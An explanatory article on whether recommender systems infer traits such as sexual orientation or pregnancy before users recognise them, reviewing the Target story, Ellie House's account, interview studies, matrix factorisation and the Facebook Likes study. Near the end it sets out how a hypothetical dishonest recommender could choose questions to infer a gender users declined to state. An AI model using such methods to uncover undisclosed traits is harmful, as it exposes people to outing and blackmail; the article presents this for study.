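# Recommendation systems that infer personal traits before users recognise them: evidence and safety implications

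## What it means for a system to know a trait first

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user by predicting what they will watch, click or buy. Netflix uses one to arrange the titles on its home page, YouTube to suggest the next video, and TikTok to pick each clip in its main feed, For You. Some people say that one of these services worked out their sexual orientation, or another trait, before they did. A trait here is a lasting fact about a person, such as sexual orientation, personality or a health condition, not a passing interest. A trait inference is a conclusion about a person's trait drawn from behaviour in which they did not state it.

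Whether a recommender system can know a trait before the user does depends largely on what "know" and "before" mean. Since these systems do not hold beliefs about their users, saying that one knew a trait can only mean that what it stored or displayed varied with the trait closely enough for an observer to have inferred the trait from it.

### What a recommender system records

Recommendation systems work from engagement signals, which are recorded reactions to an item, such as watching to the end, replaying, liking or skipping. TikTok says its For You feed uses the videos a user has watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, and their region, language and operating system. Netflix uses viewing history, ratings, the time of day, the device and how long a member stayed with a title. YouTube also uses searches, subscriptions, dislikes, taps on "not interested" and answers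 to satisfaction surveys. Users give some of these signals deliberately, but they give many more without meaning to express anything, for example by watching a clip to the end because they cannot look away.

TikTok says the system then gathers a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each one, statistical models estimate how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, or to spend a certain time on it. The system combines those estimates into one score per video, sorts the videos by score, replaces some that are too alike, and shows the result. Some signals count more than others. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and living in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. A new user picks some categories or starts with generally popular videos, and their first likes, comments and replays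 begin to narrow the feed.

Much of the prediction comes from other people's behaviour. In TikTok's example, if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you and also with a third, the system may predict that you will engage with the third. Nobody needs to know why the three videos go together. They may share a style of joke, or they may share an audience made up mostly of young lesbians, and the calculation runs the same way in both cases. (Many recommenders hold such patterns as latent factors, numbers learned from behaviour that nobody has named.)

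The system predicts the user's next action, and none of the quantities on these lists is a trait. It can still have information about traits that it does not record. Netflix says that its recommendations do not use demographic information such as age or gender. But if people who share a trait also watch similar things, recommendations based only on viewing will differ between people who have the trait and people who lack it.

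### Three meanings of "before"

A system may infer a trait before the people around the user know about it. For example, a young man knows that he is gay but has not told his family. His feed fills up with gay creators, and a brother who looks over his shoulder concludes that he is gay. This can harm him, but he learns nothing about himself from it.

A system may also reflect a trait before the user has disclosed it. For example, a woman who came out ten years ago opens a new account, states nothing about herself, and within a few days sees videos made for women who date women. This is ordinary trait inference, and it is the easiest kind to test because users already know whether they have the trait, so a researcher can compare their answers with the prediction.

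Self-recognition is the point at which a person comes to believe they have a trait, whether or not they tell anyone. The strong claim is that the person already had the trait, and the system's output already reflected it, before that point. A database can in principle show when the output changed, but the only evidence of when the person came to believe they had the trait is usually their own memory. The date someone came out to friends is a poor substitute, since years can pass between believing and telling.

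### The Target case

People often illustrate the power of such predictions with a retail story that does not separate these meanings. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, described how the American chain Target tried to identify pregnant customers. New parents change their shopping habits, and competitors send them many offers as soon as the birth record becomes public, so Target's marketers wanted to reach women in the second trimester.

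Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, started from the company's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates. Target already linked purchases to a customer number, so he could follow what these women bought as the date approached. They bought larger amounts of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Sometime in the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Purchases of scent-free soap, very large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the delivery was close. Pole could use about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date to within a small window. He applied the model to every regular female shopper in the national database and soon had a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

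The "87 percent" chance of pregnancy in Duhigg's article is for a shopper a Target employee made up as an illustration. Duhigg reports no measured success rate.

About a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with a mailer advertising maternity clothing and nursery furniture. It was addressed to his daughter, who was still at school, and he accused the store of encouraging her to get pregnant. When the manager rang some days later to apologise again, the father said he had talked to his daughter and she was due in August.

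The project is well documented. In a public keynote in October 2010, Pole described predicting when a woman is due (Abbott Analytics, *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First*, 2012). The anecdote has much weaker support. Duhigg attributes it to one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target responded to a summary of his reporting by saying that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which.

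The article also does not connect the mailer to the model. Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole spoke and who pointed Duhigg to the talk, makes this objection in Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*. He adds that somebody may have put the girl in the wrong marketing segment. Duhigg himself reports that Target began to disguise baby offers after some women reacted badly to them, placing a lawn mower beside the nappies and wineglasses beside the infant clothes. Siegel argues that a disguised mailer should not have alarmed a father. Duhigg does not say whether the disguised mailings began before or after the father's visit, which weakens this last argument.

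Chance alone could produce the scene. The AI Incident Database's *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), an essay first published on Medium, points out that if Target had mailed maternity coupons at random, some would still have reached pregnant girls whose fathers did not know. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes the data analyst Kaiser Fung on the "huge false positive issue": nobody tells stories about the women who got the coupons and were not pregnant. Fung also offers a more mundane explanation for the lawn mowers in the booklets: Target knew many of the recipients would not be pregnant. Some details seem to have been added as the story was retold, since Harford's sceptical version has the daughter buying unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, while Duhigg mentions no purchases of hers.

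Even if the Target story is entirely true, the daughter presumably knew that she was pregnant. Target would have inferred the pregnancy before her father knew and before she told Target about it, but after she knew herself. The Forbes headline that made the story famous claimed only that Target had figured it out before her father did.

Pole trained the model on women who had joined a baby registry, so all of them already knew they were pregnant. A woman who buys zinc and magnesium for a pregnancy usually knows about it too. The model therefore learned, at least in large part, how women shop once they know they are pregnant. Showing that software can detect a trait from behaviour that comes before recognition would require different evidence. Pole made a bolder promise to Duhigg, of "coupons for things you want before you even know you want them", but that claim was promotional and concerned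 wants rather than traits.

### Interest, behaviour, orientation, label and diagnosis

Predictions of pregnancy are also unusually easy to check, because pregnancy has a test and a due date. The traits described in the Netflix and TikTok accounts are harder to define and verify, and people may credit a system with predicting one trait when it predicted something else.

| | What it is | What would confirm it |
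|---|---|---|
| Interest | A subject the person likes to watch or read about | What they keep choosing over time |
| Behaviour | Something the person does, on or off the screen | A record, or an honest report |
| Orientation | A lasting pattern of sexual or romantic attraction | The person's account of whom they are attracted to |
| Identity label | The word the person uses for themselves | Asking them |
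| Diagnosis | A clinician's judgement that a person meets set criteria | A clinical assessment |

Researchers often use "sexual orientation" more broadly than the table does. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) divides it into behaviour, attraction and identity. It gives examples in which identity and behaviour differ, such as a man who calls himself gay and chooses celibacy, or a woman who calls herself a lesbian before having any sexual contact with a woman. Using "orientation" only for attraction and "label" for identity makes it clearer which one a prediction concerns.

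Many people who report same-sex attraction identify as heterosexual. In *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain*, 6.5% of men and 11.5% of women reported some same-sex attraction, and of these, 62.4% of the men and 78.4% of the women called themselves heterosexual. *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations* found a similar gap among women. On average, 90.7% identified as heterosexual, but only 66.2% reported being predominantly not attracted to women. These results are compatible with those of *Mainly heterosexual, bisexual, or other?*, in which 93.0% of "completely heterosexual" adolescents and 94.5% of heterosexual older adults reported attraction only to the opposite sex. Heterosexuals are so numerous that a small fraction of them can outnumber everyone who uses another label.

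A feed that followed attraction very accurately would show same-sex romance to many people who call themselves heterosexual. Those who reported same-sex attraction in the British survey already knew about it. If one of them starts to call himself bisexual five years later, the app will have predicted only which videos would hold his attention, not his change of label. At most, that prediction tracked an attraction he may have recognised long before he settled on a word for it. A claim that an algorithm recognised a trait first therefore needs to specify whether the person had not yet recognised the attraction or the label.

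PinkNews' *TikTok kept list of users who watched LGBTQ+ content, former employees say* (2023) reports that former staff told the Wall Street Journal the company had kept this list for at least a year. A TikTok representative defended the company by saying that the data showed interests and not necessarily identity, just as some people enjoy baking videos without being bakers. This distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring about harm. Employees had warned that someone could use the list to blackmail people in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and a blackmailer can do damage even when the inference is wrong.

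A viewing record is even weaker evidence of a diagnosis. Someone who watches dozens of videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may have the condition, but they could just as well be a teacher, the parent of a child who has it, or someone who finds the jokes funny. A clinician would need to know about symptoms, how long they have lasted and how much they interfere with daily life, and watching a video to the end establishes none of this.

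### How to score a prediction

Researchers who test trait inference often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a neighbour might claim she can spot dog owners by their coats. If she sees many pairs, each with one owner and one non-owner, and picks the owner in 80% of them, her AUC is 0.8.

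AUC doesn't account for how common dog owners are, so a neighbour with a high AUC may still not be worth trusting. The share of a population that has a trait is its base rate. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm goes off at every real fire and also at one dinner in 50 when food burns. If a real fire breaks out at one dinner in 1,000, then 1,000 dinners bring one true alarm and about 20 false ones. About 95% of the alarms are false, even though the alarm never misses a fire.

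The share of a trait model's flags that are correct also depends on how common the trait is. In the American surveys that the National Academies compare, the share of adults who identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual ranges from 1.9% to 6.5%. A hypothetical model that flags 80% of this group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else has an AUC of 0.85, counting ties as half. In a population of 1,000 with a base rate of 5%, it flags 40 of the 50 people who have the trait and 95 of the 950 who do not, so about 30% of its flags are correct. With the same model, that figure falls to about 13% at a base rate of 1.9% and rises to about 36% at 6.5%.

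Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of people with the trait whom it flags. A personal story about one correct flag cannot establish either, because measuring them also requires counting the wrong flags and the people with the trait whom the system missed.

Three candidate explanations exist for accounts in which Netflix or TikTok appeared to identify a trait before the user did. On the detection view, the trait was already present, and the person's engagement signals revealed it before they believed it themselves. On the hindsight and chance view, feeds make so many guesses about so many people that some are bound to match what a user later comes to believe, and the user remembers those and forgets the rest. On the formation view, the recommendations helped to bring about the trait, or the person's belief in it, and afterwards seem to have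 predicted it.

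## The view that the system noticed first

On the detection view, a person has a trait, the trait affects what they watch, the recommendations change to match, and the person recognises the trait only later. A philosophy column in The New European, a British newspaper, applies this view to Ellie House, a BBC journalist who says that Netflix seemed to know she was bisexual before she did. The columnist argues that the videos "didn't make her bisexual" and that Netflix's system appeared to have picked up on "tells that House had missed" and drawn conclusions she later found to be accurate.

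UnHerd's *Can Netflix tell if you're gay?* (2023) describes one possible basis for this, which is that sexual orientation is innate and that software with a large dataset can find cultural signs of it. The detection view requires that the attraction existed while the person was watching and affected what they watched, but orientation need not be innate.

A recommendation system can seem to have noticed a trait before the user did without doing anything unusual. Suppose a woman finishes a drama about two women because she finds one of them attractive, but believes she finished it for the plot. The system records that she finished it and recommends other titles its viewers liked. If she later realises that she is attracted to women, the system will seem to have noticed before she did.

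### Ellie House's account

House was 24 when she told her story to the BBC in August 2023. She realised she was bisexual in her second year at university, and writes that big technology companies seemed to have worked it out "several months before me". Until then she had always considered herself straight. She had had one long-term boyfriend, and dating was not a priority for her at the time.

House was, however, watching a lot of Netflix. PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok ‘knew journalist was bisexual before she did’* (2023) reports that she noticed more and more recommendations for series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She best remembered *You Me Her*, a comedy about a suburban married couple who bring a third person into their relationship. Netflix also suggested a film about a woman who cheats on her husband with another woman. Spotify offered her "sapphic" playlists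 (meaning love between women), with cover art of two women kissing. Her TikTok feed was full of videos by bisexual creators, although she used a work account. House says she had never searched for LGBTQ+ content.

She also compared recommendations with friends of about her age who had similar backgrounds and streaming histories. Netflix did not recommend these series to her friends, who had never heard of them.

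This comparison is the best evidence in her account. Netflix says it ignores age and gender, so if House's recommendations really did differ from her friends', the most likely reason is that they had used the service differently. Even with similar histories, a few finished episodes might have been enough to separate her from the others. But the comparison was informal. PinkNews does not report how many friends she asked, or whether anyone looked at two home pages side by side. A friend could easily have scrolled past *You Me Her* without interest and forgotten it.

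Greg Serapio-Garcia, a PhD student at the University of Cambridge who specialises in computational social psychology, told the BBC that nobody explicitly tells Netflix they are gay, but the platform can look at users who have liked "queer content". If House's viewing overlapped with theirs, the system could recommend other things they had enjoyed. She would not have had to search for anything, but she would have had to watch, or at least respond to, something these users also liked. Serapio-Garcia was describing how this could happen in general, not reporting an analysis of House's account.

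House then asked eight of the biggest platforms for the data they held on her, as UK privacy law entitled her to do. Facebook had recorded other websites she had visited and the coordinates of her home. Instagram had a list of more than 300 topics it expected to interest her. Netflix sent a spreadsheet of every trailer and programme she had watched, with the time, the device and whether she had chosen it or it had played automatically. She found no sign that any of the platforms had tagged her sexuality. Spotify told the BBC that it does not collect data on sexual orientation and that its algorithms do not predict it from what people listen to.

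The missing tag only slightly weakens the view that the system noticed first, because a recommender does not need one. House's Netflix data did not confirm the view either. According to PinkNews, the file listed what she had watched but not the titles Netflix had shown her, so it contained no record of when her recommendations changed.

The timing therefore depends on House's memory of a period probably three to five years in the past. People who retold her story have already changed it. House says the recommendations came several months before she realised she was bisexual, whereas UnHerd says they came "a full six months" before she began questioning her sexuality. UnHerd's claim is considerably stronger, because someone can question their sexuality for a long time before reaching an answer. PinkNews says she had "recently" realised, which does not fit her own statement that it happened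 at university.

### What people told interviewers

House is one person, and a journalist who was making a documentary, but interview studies have found other people who describe something similar. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) reports on an Australian study led by Justin Ellis of the university's School of Law and Justice and published in *Gender, Place & Culture*. The researchers interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 in depth. According to Ellis, several said that the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did.

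Ellis and his colleagues use the term "algorithmic outing" for cases in which a platform infers a user's LGBTQ+ identity from engagement signals and makes it visible through personalised content. Participants said TikTok in particular was quick to fill their feeds with LGBTQ+ videos.

The study was mainly about "hybrid spaces", places such as cafés, buses, workplaces and bars where people are online and in company at the same time. *LGBTQIA+ engagement with ‘hybrid spaces’ in the Hunter* (2023), a University of Newcastle recruitment notice from Ellis and three other researchers, appears to belong to the same project. It offered volunteers a $20 voucher to talk about using phones, tablets or games in public, and did not mention algorithms. If these are the people Ellis interviewed, they did not volunteer because they had a story about TikTok, so their accounts are more persuasive than a set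 of personal essays whose writers all had one. But the project was not set up to establish when anyone's feed changed.

Some participants found the experience validating. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* describes a 25-year-old lesbian from Newcastle who said that scrolling through content on an anonymous profile helped her explore her identity. One participant said that anonymity had been "really helpful" while she was working out whether she was queer. Others said that well-targeted recommendations had led them to local LGBTQ+ community spaces, where they got to know other queer and trans people.

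For others it was confronting or even frightening, Ellis says, particularly in public or semi-public settings. On a crowded bus, the person in the next seat can see a queer video that appears on someone's phone. Some participants were alarmed that apps were tracking and categorising them at all. Some worried that, because platforms also use location to choose content, an identity they were not ready to share could become visible online. To protect themselves, they used privacy settings, kept several accounts or browsed without posting. Browsing without posting hides a person from other users but is a poor defence against the recommender, which can still record how long they linger.

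Only some of this supports the detection view. Someone who fears the next passenger on the bus is afraid that other people will find out, and may have recognised the trait long ago. The University of Newcastle applies "algorithmic outing" to people who have not yet come out "to themselves or others", so the term covers both people who already know and people who don't. The 25-year-old seems to have been exploring her identity already when she scrolled anonymously. Her feed may well have matched her orientation before she was sure of it, but she already suspected it and lingered on those videos partly to find out. This is a weaker and more believable kind of detection than the one House describes, in which the recommendations arrived while House assumed she was straight.

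Smaller and earlier studies found the same mixture of reactions. Semi-structured interviews with five TikTok users in Canada, each of whom had discovered part of their queer identity on the app, revealed conflicting experiences. Because all five had made such a discovery, the interviews cannot show how often a feed suggests an identity that turns out to be wrong. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder concluded from their own interviews that LGBTQ users have a "dual experience" of TikTok. A woman who had struggled with her identity as bisexual found validation there. An Indigenous participant enjoyed videos by people from tribal communities, but following them also led the algorithm to show her videos on the same subject by people appropriating her culture.

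Some people object to the claim that TikTok knows things about people before they do. An interviewee named Jocelyn told the Washington Blade, an LGBTQ newspaper, that the claim is "scary" because it means "handing over the keys of self-identification" to an algorithm nobody understands. Her worry applies whether or not the algorithm is accurate, because people may defer to it if they believe it is.

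### Harari's thought experiment

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known argument that software could recognise a person's sexuality before that person does. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he writes that he was 21 when he realised he was gay, after several years of denial. He then imagines an algorithm in 2050 that shows a teenager pictures of attractive men and women while tracking his eye movements, blood pressure and brain activity. Within five minutes it places him on the Kinsey scale, which runs from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual. Harari says such a test could have spared him years of frustration.

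Harari then imagines the teenager at a party where his friends decide to take turns on the test, with everyone watching the results. Harari argues that refusing would not protect him, because companies and the secret police could learn what the test would show from what he watches and reads online. The algorithm that could have revealed the truth to Harari might instead reveal it only to others. Coca-Cola, for example, might show him the advertisement with a shirtless man instead of the one with a shirtless woman, and he would never know why.

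This is a thought experiment about an imaginary device, and Harari assumes that it gets the answer right. He also moves from a machine that measures the body's response to attractive people to a company that has a browsing history, which is much more indirect evidence of attraction. A 2018 Wired article quoted by PinkNews similarly speculated that future advertisers might learn what attracts a person before that person is sure of it.

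Harari's own life supports part of the detection view, because he took years to recognise an orientation he believes he already had. But he describes this as "denial", and a person in denial has usually noticed something that they refuse to accept, so there may have been less for an algorithm to discover than the story suggests.

### How someone could miss a trait of their own

Psychologists have good evidence that people misunderstand the causes of their own behaviour. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect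 when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They explain a choice by thinking of a plausible reason for it, much as an onlooker would. A viewer who says she finished a series because the writing was good may be doing the same. A recommender that records only that she finished doesn't rely on her explanation, so its engagement data can predict her future viewing better than her own account of her tastes.

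However, Nisbett and Wilson were writing about causes. They accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including what they are feeling and paying attention to. Someone who feels attraction would ordinarily know that they feel something. This research makes it plausible that they could misread the feeling, for example as admiration for an actress or curiosity about the plot. It gives no reason to think that people often fail to notice attraction altogether.

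Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) examines when other people judge someone's personality better than that person does. Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe from outside, such as anxiety. She expected others to judge better on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people's wish to think well of themselves distorts their answers. She had 165 participants rate themselves, collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers, and compared the ratings with participants' results on behavioural tests. Participants were the best judges of their own neuroticism-related traits, friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, and all the raters did about equally well on extraversion.

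The model gives conflicting predictions about sexual orientation, which Vazire did not study. Attraction is hard for others to see, so the person who feels it should be the better judge. But where a family or a religion condemns homosexuality, admitting the attraction to oneself can be painful, and this kind of pressure makes self-judgement worse. Unlike a friend, a recommender receives a record of what someone watches alone at night. It may therefore have evidence that friends lack, without the person's motive to explain it away. But it lacks nearly everything else that a friend knows. Whether the viewing record makes up for that has to be tested on the data, because it cannot be determined from either psychological study.

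### Testimony as evidence

People are good witnesses to their own experience, so there is little reason to doubt participants in several countries who say that their feeds filled with queer videos, that they felt recognised, and that this relieved or frightened them. However, they may misremember the order in which these things happened.

Users are poorly placed to say what the system computed, because they saw only its output. Headlines that Xtra, a Canadian LGBTQ magazine, collected from personal essays describe TikTok's role in different ways. One says that its algorithms "knew I was bi before I did", while another says that TikTok "made me (realize I was) gay". The first describes TikTok as detecting the writer's sexuality and the second as causing it, or at least causing the writer to recognise it, though the two writers may have had much the same experience. Xtra adds that the essays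 are often more nuanced than their titles. Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, objects that such accounts emphasise the technology and leave out other contributing factors.

Nisbett and Wilson's work supports the detection view, but it also counts against this testimony. If people are often wrong about why they watched a video, they are even less likely to know why a system recommended it. In a thesis on young queer TikTok users, Arseneault (2025) collects the two kinds of evidence separately. Eleven interviews document how users imagine the algorithm, while research personas, which are accounts set up to stand for invented users, document how TikTok personalises a feed.

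Testing House's own claim would require a dated record of the titles Netflix displayed to her and to her friends, along with something she wrote at the time about whom she was attracted to, such as a diary. Only Netflix could supply the record of titles, and the file it sent House did not include one, according to PinkNews's description.

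## How likes and viewing records reveal a trait

Engineers commonly build recommenders with matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called a vector. Such a recommender could tailor its output to a trait without storing a label for it, as may have happened with Ellie House. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) reported a version that performed well on Netflix's large and very patchy set of ratings, with computing time that grew only in proportion to the number of ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reported that the Netflix Prize competition had shown the method to be better than the older nearest-neighbour techniques.

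Many newer systems use neural networks or graphs of who watched what. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sorts recommenders of this kind into matrix, neural and graph-based types, and notes that all three learn vectors for users and items. The simplest type is therefore a fair guide to the others.

### How the vectors are fitted

The system starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each user watches only a small part of the catalogue. In the invented example below, five men have each rated some of five films from 0 to 5.

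| | Musical | Gay romance | Heist comedy | Car-chase thriller | War film | User's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | – | (2, 0) |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Carl | 4 | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Dev | – | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | (0, 2) |
| Eli | 5 | – | 3 | 4 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| Film's vector | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | |

To predict a mark, the system multiplies the first number in the user's vector by the first number in the film's, multiplies the second numbers in the same way, and adds the two products. This sum is called the dot product. For Adam and the musical, it is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4, which is the mark Adam gave.

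The system learns these vectors by starting with small random numbers and correcting them against the known marks. Suppose Eli's vector starts at (1, 0.5) and the musical's at (1, 1). The predicted mark is 1.5, but Eli gave the film 5, so the error is 3.5. The system multiplies the error by a small step size, say 0.1, to get 0.35. It then adds 0.35 times the musical's vector to Eli's, and 0.35 times Eli's old vector to the musical's. Eli's vector is now (1.35, 0.85) and the musical's is (1.35, 1.175), which raises the prediction to about 2.8. The system repeats this many times for every known mark, until the total error stops falling.

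Written out, it looks for the user vectors u and film vectors v that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (mark − u · v)² + λ (Σ |u|² + Σ |v|²)

The first part is the squared error over the known marks. The second part penalises large numbers in the vectors, so that the system does not fit a person's vector too closely to their ratings when they have rated only three films. The example leaves out the penalty, and its vectors reproduce all 20 known marks exactly.

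Eli has not watched the gay romance or any other film with a gay theme. His predicted mark for it is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, the same mark he gave the thriller, his second favourite. The other four men gave the romance 2 on average. Eli's prediction comes entirely from the pattern of marks. Adam, Dev and Eli have all marked the heist comedy and the thriller, and on both films Eli's mark equals Adam's plus half of Dev's. Adam gave the romance 4 and Dev gave it 0, so the same sum gives 4 for Eli. Any other set of two-number vectors that fitted the known marks exactly would also predict 4.

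Services that collect few ratings can instead fill the table with ones for items a user watched or liked and zeros for the rest, and the arithmetic is much the same.

### A trait as a direction

Suppose Adam and Ben say on their profiles they are gay, Carl and Dev say they are straight, and Eli says nothing. An analyst with access to the vectors can fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability. The sum is s = a + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two numbers in a man's vector, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Fitting means choosing the constant a and the weights w₁ and w₂ so that the probability is high for men who said they were gay and low for men who said they were straight.

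Four men are too few for this, but suppose that a larger group of similar men gives weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. Eli's sum is then 2 − 1 = 1, and his probability of being gay is about 73%. (Half of the disclosed men here are gay. In a realistic population the constant would be well below zero and Eli's probability much lower.)

The two weights define a direction in the space of user vectors, up on the first number and down on the second. If a user's vector moves one unit up on the first number and one unit down on the second, his predicted mark rises by 2 for the gay romance and by 1 for the musical. It stays the same for the heist comedy and falls by 1 for the thriller and by 2 for the war film. The recommender's ranking of films therefore shifts with the trait, even if nobody fits the regression and the system has no label for the trait.

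The example also shows that a user's vector alone does not establish his sexual orientation. A straight man who loves musicals and is lukewarm about war films would have the same vector as Eli and get the same 4. The two numbers in the vector also have no fixed meaning. An engineer could rotate all the vectors by the same angle without changing any prediction, and the trait would then correspond to a different combination of the two numbers.

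*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a recommender must leak some information about a trait under one condition: its predictions must reduce uncertainty about what users choose by more than the uncertainty that would remain if the trait were known. The user vectors then carry at least as much information about the trait as the predictions do. The proof does not support the paper's broader conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic. Knowing that someone is a woman, for example, leaves nearly all the uncertainty about which film she will watch next, and no recommender removes that much. Whether a recommender leaks ordinary traits, and how much, therefore has to be measured, as several groups have done.

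### Facebook Likes

The best-known measurement comes from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used Facebook data from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had installed an app called myPersonality. The app gave the researchers the volunteers' profiles, their answers to psychological tests and their Likes (the pages and posts they had marked with Facebook's thumbs-up). The paper discloses that Stillwell owned the app and earned revenue from it.

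The procedure had the same two steps as the invented example. The researchers built a table of 58,466 users by 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where a user had clicked Like and a 0 elsewhere. They reduced each row to 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorisation that works on a table without gaps. They then fitted a logistic regression for each yes-or-no trait and a linear regression for each numerical one, and tested each on users they had left out of the fitting. For sexual orientation they used only 30 numbers per user, because fewer users had supplied that information.

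| Trait | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 |
| Gender | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | AUC 0.82 |
| Lesbian or heterosexual, women | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | correlation 0.75 |
| Openness (a personality trait) | correlation 0.43 |
| Satisfaction with life | correlation 0.17 |

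Likes predicted people's openness scores nearly as well as a second sitting of the questionnaire did. The correlation looks low by itself, but scores from two sittings correlated at only 0.50. For the other personality traits, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores roughly half as strongly as scores from two sittings correlated with each other.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay", so avoiding those pages would have hidden very little. The model relied mostly on weaker but far more popular clues, such as likes for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Good predictors of male homosexuality included liking the musical *Wicked* and Mac Cosmetics, while liking the Wu-Tang Clan predicted heterosexuality. Some predictors have no evident explanation, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

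People often overstate these results. The abstract says that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and heterosexual men in 88% of cases, but that figure is an AUC, not the chance of being right about any one man. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, write that the study predicted traits including happiness and parental separation with 85–95% accuracy. The study reported a correlation of 0.17 for happiness and an AUC of 0.60 for parental separation.

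A larger difficulty for the detection view is that Kosinski and colleagues took orientation from the Facebook profile field "Interested in". Everyone labelled gay had therefore already recognised an interest in their own sex and entered it there. Their Likes may partly reflect a social life that began after they came out, and a man who has not recognised his attraction to men might like different things. Target's baby-registry data had the same problem. The study also had no separate category for bisexual people, so it did not test the trait House describes.

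The figures also come from Facebook in about 2012, when Likes were public by default, and the pages that distinguished the groups then may not do so now. Later researchers have inferred gender, age and politics from film and television ratings and from listening records. These results support the general method but do not confirm the figure of 0.88 for gay men.

Two of the same researchers later compared software with human judges. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by Facebook friends, who filled in a questionnaire about the volunteers. Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of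 personality than friends* described this result as a computer beating most friends and family.

The gap is real but modest, since the two correlations correspond to about 31% and 24% of the variation in scores. A more important limit is that accuracy was measured against people's own descriptions of themselves, so high accuracy cannot show that a model noticed something they missed.

Youyou and colleagues avoid this problem in one part of the study, where they also tried to predict outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some outcomes, the computer's personality scores predicted better than the volunteers' own scores did. This is the closest the study comes to showing that software can outdo self-knowledge, but the advantage may not come from measuring personality better. Someone's Likes may include a politician or a brand of beer, so scores built from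 Likes can carry information about politics and drinking that is unrelated to personality.

### Choosing the question that reveals most

The Facebook researchers used whatever people had already liked. A recommender has a further advantage because it chooses what the user sees. In *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013), Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues at the technology company Technicolor asked what a hypothetical dishonest recommender could do with that power.

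Many services ask new users to rate a few items as a starting point for recommendations. In the scenario, the service uses these questions to learn something the user has declined to state, such as gender. It learns the usual vectors for users and films from the ratings of other users who did state their gender. It also learns an extra number for each combination of film and gender, which measures how much higher or lower users of that gender rate the film after accounting for individual taste. A predicted rating is the dot product of the user's and film's vectors plus the extra number for that film and the user's gender.

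Once the new user has rated some films, the system calculates how probable those ratings would be from a woman and from a man, averaging over all the tastes the user might have. It picks the sex that makes the ratings more probable. In effect, it adds up the ratings, giving the most weight to films that men and women rate most differently, and discounts variation that ordinary differences in taste would explain.

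The next film comes from a loop:

1. For every film the user has not yet rated, consider each rating she might give and how likely it is, judging by her answers so far.
2. For each possible rating, compute how likely the system would then be to guess her gender wrongly.
3. Average these error rates, and ask about the film with the lowest average.
4. Add her answer and start again, stopping once the confidence in the guess passes a set level.

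A simplified case with yes-or-no answers shows why this works. Suppose the system starts with even odds that a user is a woman or a man. Film A appeals to 80% of women and 20% of men, so the system's best guess after either answer will be wrong 20% of the time. Film B appeals to 60% of women and 50% of men, so the best guess after an answer about it will be wrong 45% of the time. The system therefore asks about film A first. After that, the most useful question depends on the user's earlier answers.

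Bhagat and colleagues also tried a cruder strategy of asking about films in order of the gap between the groups, biggest first, regardless of the answers.

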